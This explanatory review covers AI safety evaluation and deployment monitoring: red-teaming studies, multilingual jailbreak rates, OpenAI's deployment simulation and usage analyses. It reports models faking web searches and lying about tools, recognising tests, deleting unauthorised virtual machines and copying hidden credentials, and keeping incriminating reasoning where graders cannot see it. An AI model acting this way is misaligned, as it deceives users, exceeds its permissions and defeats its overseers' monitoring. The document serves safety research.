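The 4% figure is a share of all generative AI papers, including work on model design that has nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues also give the percentage of papers on each topic that count as safety research. Applying those percentages to the table suggests that about 114 of 693 safety papers (again after splitting credit), or 16%, touch on one of the eight topics. This rough estimate ignores overlap between topics, but it is about three times the combined share for all generative AI papers.

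The keywords also identify a paper's topic, not whether the research studied real use. A laboratory test of a model on hospital notes would count, but a study of live chatbot conversations would not if its abstract contained none of the keywords. The terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper that referred only to patients and doctors would not count either. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's own summary of the result, therefore claims more than the search can establish when it says that only 4% of generative AI papers address the impacts of real-world deployment.

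Even a perfect count of papers would be a weak measure of effort, because product-safety teams publish little. An engineer may spend six months improving a misuse classifier without publishing a paper. The authors also left out system cards, where companies report much of their testing. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the authors cite reporting that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons. A fall in papers on a topic can therefore mean that a company stopped the work or only stopped publishing it.

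Companies probably keep more of their deployment research secret than of their alignment research. Strauss and colleagues point out that logs from live products contain customers' data and may reveal faults that someone could sue over. If a company studied its products intensively and kept the results private, its publication record might look much as it does now. The paper count also ends in March 2025, before the monitoring programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since described, so it can't show whether the balance has changed.

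The count is better evidence of what was publicly known than of what companies knew privately. Outsiders had little published research on several common uses of AI. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving them tiered access to records from deployed systems. Academics would get capped samples, accredited auditors would get deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand more. They also recommend legal protection for companies that share data and researchers who examine it. These measures would help most with the gaps that universities can't fill by running another benchmark.

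### How test writers choose their material

Paper counts also can't show why a tester picks one prompt over another. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) put this question to people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to make a language model misbehave. They searched two public platforms for such datasets, identified 107 potential interviewees and ranked them by how often others had downloaded, bookmarked or cited their work. They invited 76, starting from the top, and interviewed 22 for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

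Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through a practically endless space of possible prompts. The goal was to find as many successful attacks as possible, and as varied a set as possible. A common measure was the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. That measure doesn't give more weight to prompts that real users might type, or account for where the model is used, though the same answer might be harmless in a writing tool and dangerous in a medical one.

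People who reuse a dataset usually adopt its definition of harm too. One participant had worked with BeaverTails, a popular dataset with 14 categories of harm, and found that many of its more than 100 harmful actions were rewordings of one another. Another considered his dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy. As with Gaikwad's automated attackers, covering the whole list couldn't reveal what the list had left out. Deciding which prompts to reuse also takes judgement. One participant chose mostly requests about illegal acts because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities.

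Testers who build a dataset from scratch have more freedom, so their own judgement matters more. One participant, building a dataset about social stigmas, kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Such choices are defensible, but someone who later runs the tests elsewhere may not know about them.

Another omission is the long conversations people often have with chatbots. Nineteen participants tested single exchanges, with one prompt and one answer. A model may refuse a direct request but comply after several turns that conceal the request's purpose. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English. Single-prompt tests can't detect that difference, however many prompts they include.

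The interviewers also noticed that participants seldom specified whom a harmful answer would harm, and generally judged risk for a generic user rather than separately for groups such as children or older people. Answers can also differ by language. One participant asked a model in English and Chinese whether long use of a mobile phone would affect his eyesight. The English answer was a harsh warning that he would ruin his vision, while the Chinese answer was not to worry and to keep using the phone. None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

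A few participants worked differently. One first asked what the application was, such as an insurance company's customer agent, and then chose data to suit it. Another collected real users' attempts to manipulate a chatbot, read them, and then sorted them into six types. Sorting this way can reveal harms that nobody listed beforehand, but the results depend on how the researcher interprets each conversation.

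The study is a poor guide to red teams inside AI companies. Fifteen participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry, though the authors had invited 16 industry practitioners. They also excluded datasets on security exploits and code generation, so the sample has little to do with coding agents. Recruiting through public datasets probably also favours single-exchange testing, because separate prompts are easy to package and share. At least some of the interviews seem to date from around 2024, because one participant described the field as about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The findings apply more directly to public test sets, since the authors sought out the makers and users of popular ones.

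A second interview study, *Organization Matters* (2025), compares red teamers in universities and industry, and finds that those in industry often work within tighter constraints. One participant was given a list of keywords and said that the team's discussions "are limited to the assigned keywords". This is only one participant's account, but it suggests that narrow assignments are another reason for narrow tests. Hiring testers with broader backgrounds won't help much if their assignments stay narrow.

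### The model and the application around it

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the field has lost sight of red teaming's original purpose. Military red teams challenged the assumptions behind a plan. AI companies, they argue, mostly look for flaws in models they have already built, and pay too little attention to the applications around those models and the people who use them.

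They propose to keep testing models but to add red teaming of the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it would look for ways that users might rely too much on the system and check that operators can see what the system is doing. At deployment, it would test what happens when an update fails, and later it would check whether staff have begun to ignore alerts because of false alarms. Sending thousands of adversarial prompts to the model alone would reveal almost nothing about these problems.

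Majumdar and colleagues' position paper has no data of its own, so it can't establish what share of red teaming is too narrow. It cites the Microsoft red team's paper to support the charge that many testers neglect production systems, but that team itself starts from the product and its uses. The best support for the argument is probably the US government's test of ChatGPT Agent, which Majumdar and colleagues don't discuss. The attack in that test depended on how the product's parts fitted together.

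The strongest reason to concentrate on the model anyway is that an improvement to it can reach every product built on it. Suppose 10,000 products use the same model, and one kind of request makes it give dangerous advice in all of them. The developer can retrain the model once, or 10,000 companies can each add a filter. Retraining also protects the customers of small firms with no security staff, and of products the developer has never heard of. Majumdar and colleagues observe that failures may carry over from one system to another. They use this to argue for shared reporting of flaws, but it is also a reason to fix flaws in the model itself.

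The advantage has limits. A product gets the improvement only when it moves to the new version, and a company running its own copy of an older model may never do so. Some safeguards are also outside the model, and Strauss and colleagues note that many of the protections in a developer's own app may be missing when another company uses the model through the API. Other failures can't be fully fixed by changing the model. If an agent has permission to delete a customer database, better training may make the deletion less likely, but only the people who run the application can remove the permission.

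It makes sense for a developer to test for failures that would look much the same in most products, and for the company deploying the model to test whatever depends on its own data, permissions and users. A developer can't run those company-specific tests for thousands of customers, even with a very large red team. But the deploying company may not run them either, particularly if no one there thinks they are responsible for testing.

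### Organisations that deploy AI

Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* reports a survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering across ten countries. Engineers use "observability" to mean the ability to work out what a system is doing from its logs and measurements. Monitoring AI was a priority for their organisation, said 87% of respondents, but 56% said they could not measure things like the quality of a model's responses.

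Responsibility for monitoring AI was often unclear. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), 38% said their organisation had not yet clearly defined who owned and was accountable for this work, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets stuck in a loop and calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. The engineers see a performance fault, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. If nobody has decided who owns the agent, each team may reasonably leave it to the other.

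Some organisations want monitoring that they don't have. Of those surveyed, 85% said it was important to be able to see hallucinations, and 58% said their organisation could monitor for them effectively. Depending on how much these two groups overlap, between 27% and 42% of respondents considered this important but did not say their organisation could do it effectively. The true gap could be wider, because respondents judged their own organisation's monitoring and nobody tested it.

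Cisco has a commercial interest in these results because it owns Splunk, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. In September 2026, a month before Cisco published the survey, Splunk announced the general release of one product for monitoring agents and another for tracking AI costs, according to ITmedia's *AIにコードを書かせ放題で大丈夫？* (2026), a Japanese trade report. Respondents' two main complaints in the survey were that companies can't measure how well their agents work and can't predict their AI bills. Cisco's interest doesn't make the answers false, but it is a good reason not to treat 38% as a neutral estimate.

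The ownership figure also doesn't measure how much companies monitor. A company can put someone in charge of monitoring and still review almost nothing, or log everything its agents do without a clear owner. The survey also doesn't separate harmful behaviour from slow service or poor answers, the more usual concerns of people who run IT systems.

Independent figures on ownership are hard to find. In a Cisco survey of a different group earlier in the year, *Agentic AI Takes Center Stage in CISOs' Path to Digital Resilience* (2026), nearly all of 650 chief information security officers said they were now responsible for AI governance and risk management. The two surveys may be compatible, since an executive can be responsible for AI risk while the engineers running an agent still don't know who is supposed to read its alerts. Security chiefs may also overstate how settled ownership is, or engineers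 may not have heard about decisions made above them. An organisation with no commercial interest in the answer could find out by asking both groups at the same companies who dealt with the last alert.

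## Experiments that bring tests closer to real use

Interviews with test writers can show how their prompts differ from real use, but not how many failures the tests miss as a result. Some researchers have tried to measure this by changing the language of a test and counting the failures again. Others have brought in members of the public as testers. OpenAI has built tests from its users' past conversations. These tests are much closer to ordinary use but still depend on what people did with earlier models.

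### The same requests in other languages

In September 2026 Gaikwad gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark in English, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. A translation model put the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a small classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The experiment ran on a laptop in about two hours.

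Gaikwad left out the 25 requests about copyright because they turned out to measure ability. The model would reproduce English song lyrics when asked, but it couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba at all. The remaining 75 requests gave these results:

| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 standard requests | Unsafe answers to 25 requests with added context | Total of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
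| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The five other languages produced 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts, or 9.3%. Gaikwad's one-sided Fisher test gives a 0.0013 chance of a split this uneven if English and the other languages had the same true rate. But the test treats the 375 prompts as independent, when they are 75 requests each translated into five languages, so one badly handled request could count as five failures. Comparing English with one language at a time avoids this problem. If a request that failed in only one of the two languages was equally likely to fail in either, the chance that all eight such failures would be in Swahili is 1/2⁸, or 0.4%. For Tagalog, with five failures, the chance is about 3%. The difference is probably real, but the Fisher test overstates the evidence for it.

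The cause of the difference is less certain. A poor translation may change the meaning of a request, and a classifier may misclassify an answer in Yoruba. As a partial check on the translations, Gaikwad kept only the prompts on which two translation systems broadly agreed. No language's rate changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. There was no similar check on the classifier, and no Yoruba speaker read the six answers behind the 24% failure rate for Yoruba requests with context.

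Gaikwad suggests treating the figures as a lower bound, since machine translation loses the slang and local references that real users would include. But a classifier that wrongly labels harmless Yoruba answers as unsafe would push the figures up, so the true rate could be higher or lower. A small model from 2024 is also a poor guide to the size of the gap in the best current models.

Gaikwad cites similar evidence from MM-ART, an automated method for red teaming in several languages, which found up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single-turn English ones with the same models. That comparison changed both the language and the length of the conversations. The experiment that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite found that longer conversations raise failure rates even in English, so language can't account for all of the increase.

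UbuntuGuard, a benchmark for African languages, starts from queries written by 155 African experts in different fields instead of translated English ones. UbuntuGuard reports that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages, and that safety learned in English carries over only in part. Safety classifiers built mainly around English also became much less accurate on prompts fully adapted to African languages. These findings support Gaikwad's general point, but they also give reason to distrust the automated judge in Gaikwad's experiment.

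### From missing languages to missing harms

Gaikwad argues that a threat model reflects the people who wrote it, so developers need testers whose circumstances differ from their own. The people who write the standard benchmarks mostly work in English and have American or British law and Western institutions in mind. Gaikwad cites STAR, a red-teaming framework, as evidence that testers tend to catch the failures their background has prepared them to expect.

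Gaikwad's experiment only partly supports the next premise, that a test built from a list seldom reveals harms the list omits. All 75 requests came from HarmBench, so translating them exposed familiar harms in languages the benchmark had left out, but couldn't expose a type of harm it didn't include.

Gaikwad's last premise, that automation can't extend the list, again draws on cryptography. In his study of bank-machine fraud, Ross Anderson argued that cryptographers overlooked some attacks because they were trained as mathematicians and looked for mathematical ones. Automated code-breaking improved for decades, but researchers with other backgrounds, not automation, discovered the attacks that later widened the field, such as recovering a secret key from the time or electric current that a computation uses.

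This last premise is doubtful because Gaikwad's own experiment was almost entirely automated. Once Gaikwad had chosen the languages, software translated the requests, put them to the model and judged the answers, with no native speakers involved. A developer who accepts the finding could add twenty more languages in a few days without hiring anyone. Native speakers would matter more for what translation loses, such as local euphemisms, political and religious references, and the mixing of two languages in one sentence.

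Finding a gap doesn't guarantee that anyone will close it. Researchers had documented by 2005 that skin colour affects pulse oximeters, but no fix followed. That was fifteen years before the study that found the devices missed low oxygen much more often in Black patients. Gaikwad's other medical example turned out better because a regulator acted. The US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, then issued a guideline that made including women a standing expectation. Gaikwad wants similar pressure on AI benchmarks, with publishers required to state which languages, jurisdictions and settings their benchmarks cover, and regular funding for testing outside the West.

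Developers may not need a complete list before release if they can fix whatever it missed once users report it. Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent. In 2023, researchers who put harmful requests to GPT-4 in less widely used languages got past its safeguards 79% of the time, far more often than in the new experiment. Gaikwad considers the lower rate consistent with two more years of safety training in many languages, but the experiments used different models, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress.

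Gaikwad responds that someone has to report a harm before a developer can fix it. Whether anyone does depends on the victim's language and access to an institution that will pass the report on, and public incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. If reports come mainly from English speakers, fixing the reported problems faster will mostly help English speakers. This argument seems right for harms that become known only through complaints or news stories, but it is less convincing for harms that a developer could find in its own records, which include conversations from users who never complain.

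Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as local testers do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and jurisdictions.
- Incident reporting has no bias by language or access, and takes in non-English harms as quickly as English ones.

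Gaikwad's experiment is a first test of the second prediction. If unsafe answers had been equally common in English, that would have seriously weakened the argument. But testing the first prediction would be the most useful, because it would show what developers gain by paying local testers as well as running software.

### Testers from outside the company

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three attempts to bring in such testers, all in late 2024. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that employs several of the authors, helped organise them with public bodies. Kennedy and colleagues argue for public exercises partly because they think in-house teams aren't diverse enough and favour the developer's categories of harm over the ones users would name.

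The largest experiment took place online in September and October as part of a NIST pilot. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three systems break their rules: a meal planner that shouldn't give harmful food advice, a travel adviser that shouldn't make factual errors or suggest nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide that shouldn't reveal spoilers. Developers' lists of catastrophic risks leave out everyday uses like these.

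The organisers then recruited from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a cybersecurity conference in October. Two teams of testers attacked office software from four companies, looking for failures in six categories of risk taken from a leading framework. They also had to judge whether those categories were useful for this work. This judgement matters more for coverage than the attacks because it let the testers say if the list of categories was wrong.

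A third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. It comes closest to what Gaikwad recommends, since participants tested models in their own languages instead of using translations. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise produced useful data for building new benchmarks, so later automated tests could reuse the results.

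These exercises show that a public body can recruit hundreds of testers and get them to work on realistic applications, but not how much the testers add. Kennedy and colleagues' short paper describes how the exercises worked but doesn't list any harms that outside testers found and in-house categories had missed. To measure the benefit, organisers would have to give an in-house team the same systems and amount of time, then compare the kinds of failure each group found. The volunteers also weren't a random sample of users, and choosing the highest scorers for the second exercise probably made its teams better at attacking software but less like the people who use it at work.

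### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's latest kind of production evaluation is called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it.
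2. The unreleased model writes a new reply to the same message, in a setting meant to resemble the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the instructions that a grading model will use for each kind, and counts how often each one occurs. Those rates are the forecast for the new model.
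5. After release, OpenAI applies the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked the old model to check a sum on the web. The new model gets the same request and the same earlier messages, and the grader checks whether it ran the search it claims to have run. Testers don't have to invent a scenario, and ordinary requests appear in the test about as often as they do in use.

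Williams and colleagues studied four releases in the GPT-5 series using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The researchers also excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, employees' conversations and anything with a file attached. An attached file often means someone is using ChatGPT for work, so even within ChatGPT the sample probably leaves out a good deal of work use.

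The audit's best result was detecting what OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The audit found this behaviour when the researchers later simulated that model's release, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases.

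This partly answers Gaikwad's claim about automation, since an automated audit of realistic conversations can apparently add to the list. But the audit was already roughly aimed at finding models that deceive their users or cheat on tasks. Harms that depend on local politics or customs might be much harder to detect this way.

One success is also little evidence about how often the audit would fail. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would always catch a new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in their sample of about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The audit found nothing new, so if the assumption is right, new behaviours above that rate are unlikely. But the only case that supports the assumption is calculator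 hacking, which was fairly common.

### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues therefore compared real conversations, replayed ones and conventional tests, all with GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model whether each transcript came from a test, and they searched the original model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or supervised.

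| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| The model reasons about how it is graded or supervised | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

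The conventional tests were easy to recognise mostly because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some real conversations also looked like tests because users were informally testing the chatbot or asking for help with school assignments.

The replayed conversations were very close to the real ones, which is good evidence that using real messages removes the obvious clues. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own past conversations in this comparison. A new model would be continuing a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the experiment didn't test whether it would notice the difference in style.

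### Forecasts and what happened

Deployment simulation predicts the rate of a behavior, which OpenAI can check after release, whereas conventional tests usually produce a score without a prediction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

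The GPT-5.4 results in Williams and colleagues' paper include both kinds. These rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
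| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. It anticipated a threefold rise that nobody could have inferred from the old model's record. But the forecast for calculator hacking, the behaviour that best demonstrates the audit, was the worst of the 20. It was too low by a factor of 21, and OpenAI would have been closer if it had assumed no change.

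Assuming that rates won't change between models is a hard method to beat. Before looking at the results, the researchers registered a prediction that their simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than reusing the previous model's rates. The data didn't support this. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more useful in the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of them. These are the categories a developer most needs to know about, but it can't identify them in advance.

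The simulation did better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Among 13 cases of disallowed content in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7, which is about what chance would give. The difficult prompts are meant to show how a model copes in bad cases, and a model can improve on those while getting slightly worse in ordinary conversations, so this result isn't really a fault in the prompts.

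The GPT-5.4 forecasts weren't quite made before release either. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured their method. They disclose all of this, and none of it suggests they fitted the forecasts to the results. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 in March would have had only the first set.

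The researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find out where the errors came from. Any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation, such as a web tool that worked differently. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a faulty simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

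Outsiders can use the method too, although less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data, and they identified the better of two models about 64% of the time. An auditor could use WildChat to compare models from different companies, which is difficult with private records. But the researchers checked the results only against OpenAI's products, and WildChat may suit those unusually well because its conversations came from ChatGPT.

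### Replaying the work of coding agents

Chats are easier to replay than a coding agent's work because a reply is mostly text. A coding agent changes files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. If OpenAI replayed that work with live tools, an unreleased model would be acting on real systems and might do the damage the test was meant to predict.

OpenAI instead uses another model to simulate the agent's tools. If the agent tries to open a file, the simulator predicts what the real computer would have returned. It can consult a copy of the code from the time of the original session, the record of that session, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to network services. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judging model saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked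 the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the new model and GPT-5.5 continue tasks from its own staff's coding work, and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It took no level 4 actions, which are those that form part of a wider misaligned plan.

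OpenAI also gives examples from its monitoring of the model's actual work. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those, possibly losing someone's unsaved work. In another case, it searched hidden stores of login credentials without permission and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. A question-and-answer test of harmful requests would be unlikely to reveal either failure, because the users' requests were legitimate.

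The increase in level 3 actions was about as large in real internal use as in the simulation, which is a useful check on the method. But some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result is weaker evidence that OpenAI could have predicted the increase before anyone inside the company used the model. The simulation was also less realistic than the one in the earlier study, and fooled the judge 42% of the time.

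For ChatGPT, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, misrepresent completed work about 30% less often, and show no calculator hacking. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for the number of categories it checked. Across 20 categories, that standard would produce up to two false alarms on average.

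OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. This is a drawback, since being able to check forecasts is one of the method's main attractions. It makes sense to improve a simulation between releases, but a developer that wants a track record of its forecasts also has to keep the old version running long enough to score them.

A newer result shows how much the method depends on the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra respects limits better. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and its graders had relied on the model's written reasoning to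 detect misalignment in the GPT-5.6 simulation. Some of the drop may therefore be because misbehaviour has become harder to detect.

### What old traffic leaves out

Replaying a million conversations won't reveal much about very rare events. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore still recommends red teaming and targeted tests for rare and severe harms.

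Small groups of users can be missed in the same way. A random sample includes the languages people use, which partly closes the gap that Gaikwad describes. But if 1% of 200,000 sampled conversations are in Swahili, a failure that occurs 50 times per 100,000 replies would be expected to appear only once in those 2,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues report rates by type of misbehaviour, not by language, so a problem confined to one language might not show up in the average. The sample also excludes people who don't use ChatGPT yet.

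Replaying more past conversations can't show how a new model will handle new uses, because people ask a model for what they think it can do. Someone who knows that the current model loses track of long jobs may ask it to fix one function, then ask its successor to fix the whole program. The old records contain only the small request. New tools create the same problem. If a company connects its chatbot to customers' bank accounts for the first time, no past conversation will contain a mistaken transfer.

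Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their forecasts held up reasonably well as users moved from one GPT-5 model to the next, but these models were fairly similar, and they warn against assuming the same after a sudden jump in what models can do. Use also changes while the model stays the same. In their data, a typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which should help with gradual changes.

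Users may also respond differently to a new model. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show whether a warmer reply would have kept someone talking longer or a more confident one would have persuaded them not to see a doctor. Simulating several turns didn't improve the forecasts much in preliminary experiments, but simulated users are only a guess about how people will react. If users' reactions mattered, one would expect errors like the threefold underestimate for emotional reliance, though faults in the simulation could also explain it.

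A replay also covers only the settings whose records the developer uses. OpenAI built these simulations from ChatGPT conversations and its employees' coding tasks. Even a perfect replay of both would not have recreated the cybersecurity evaluations during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

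## What usage records and incident databases show

Records of real use can also help a developer choose what to test. Anthropic and OpenAI publish summaries of how people use their chatbots, and a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute has pieced together a rougher record of the tools that AI agents use. Public databases collect reports of harm, mostly from the news, and developers describe some of the misuse they find. These records give some idea of what a test plan might miss, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

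### What people ask Claude to do

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to group conversations by topic without staff having to read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model titles the groups and arranges them into a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from a broad topic such as writing to a narrow one such as dark comedy. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts, because even a summary might identify someone. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio sorted 94% correctly.

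The researchers then ran Clio on a million random conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10% of conversations. Writing, research and education each made up between 6% and 10%. The conversations also included thousands of smaller uses that few testers would think to include, such as interpreting dreams and running fantasy role-playing games.

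Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning the conversations were, and the researchers compared its ratings with how often the classifiers flagged each group of conversations. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of game characters. The check found these errors without anyone having to predict them, but it would miss any harm that both the model and the classifiers overlooked, because the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct.

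Anthropic has since published regular reports on Claude's use, called the Economic Index. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that the March 2026 edition used a million conversations from one week in February, drawn from Claude.ai and the company's API. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24% in November. A test plan built around the ten most common tasks would therefore have covered about a fifth less of that traffic after three months.

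One week can also be a poor sample of a year. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which draws on conversations from every day, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly half at weekends. A developer that builds a production evaluation from an ordinary working week will include too few tax questions and too little personal use.

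The June report also sorts conversations by what Claude produced. In Claude's chat app and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. People worked very differently in Claude Code, a coding agent, where a typical session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced one. This difference matters for monitoring as well as testing. For example, OpenAI's method of detecting mistakes from users' reactions gets little evidence from a user who writes once and leaves.

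### What people ask ChatGPT to do

OpenAI's first large study of ChatGPT use covered May 2024 to June 2025. The company now publishes a regularly updated series, which covers July 2024 to September 2026 but includes only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. For the series, OpenAI samples messages and classifies them by topic, by whether they concern work, and by whether the user wants an answer or something done.

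Practical guidance accounts for 28.8% of global ChatGPT use, according to OpenAI data cited in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). Multimedia is the fastest-growing category. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* puts it at 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A text-only test set would cover very little multimedia use.

Some groups of users can differ widely from global averages. In the Australian study, practical guidance made up only 14.7% of conversations and self-expression 16.7%. These conversations came from WildChat, the public collection that Williams and colleagues used for their outside forecasts. WildChat's volunteers may differ from other ChatGPT users in many ways, so nationality may not explain the gap.

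*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers derived topics from the conversations and found distinct local uses, including health, religion, translation and earning money online. A fixed list of categories had merged these into generic ones. A developer using such a list might see many conversations labelled "information seeking" and not realise that some involved religious advice, which may call for different tests.

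The same study found that "expressive" conversations, in which someone discloses something personal while making a concrete request, had grown to a fifth or more of use. OpenAI's 2025 study put advice on relationships and feelings, together with personal reflection, at only 1.9% of conversations, as The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports, but the two studies count different things. If someone mentions a divorce while asking for help with a household budget, the first study would count the conversation as expressive, while OpenAI might well count it as practical guidance. For a team testing how a model treats distressed users, 1.9% could therefore be far too low. The first study relied on conversations donated by volunteers, though, so its figure may not hold for all users.

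### Traffic missing from the records

Business use is the largest known omission. OpenAI's series leaves out accounts that institutions manage, and the original Clio results left out business and API customers. The Economic Index includes API traffic, which Anthropic (2026) describes as mostly business use, but only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic. Clio excludes customers with no-retention agreements, so some of the most sensitive uses may get little study.

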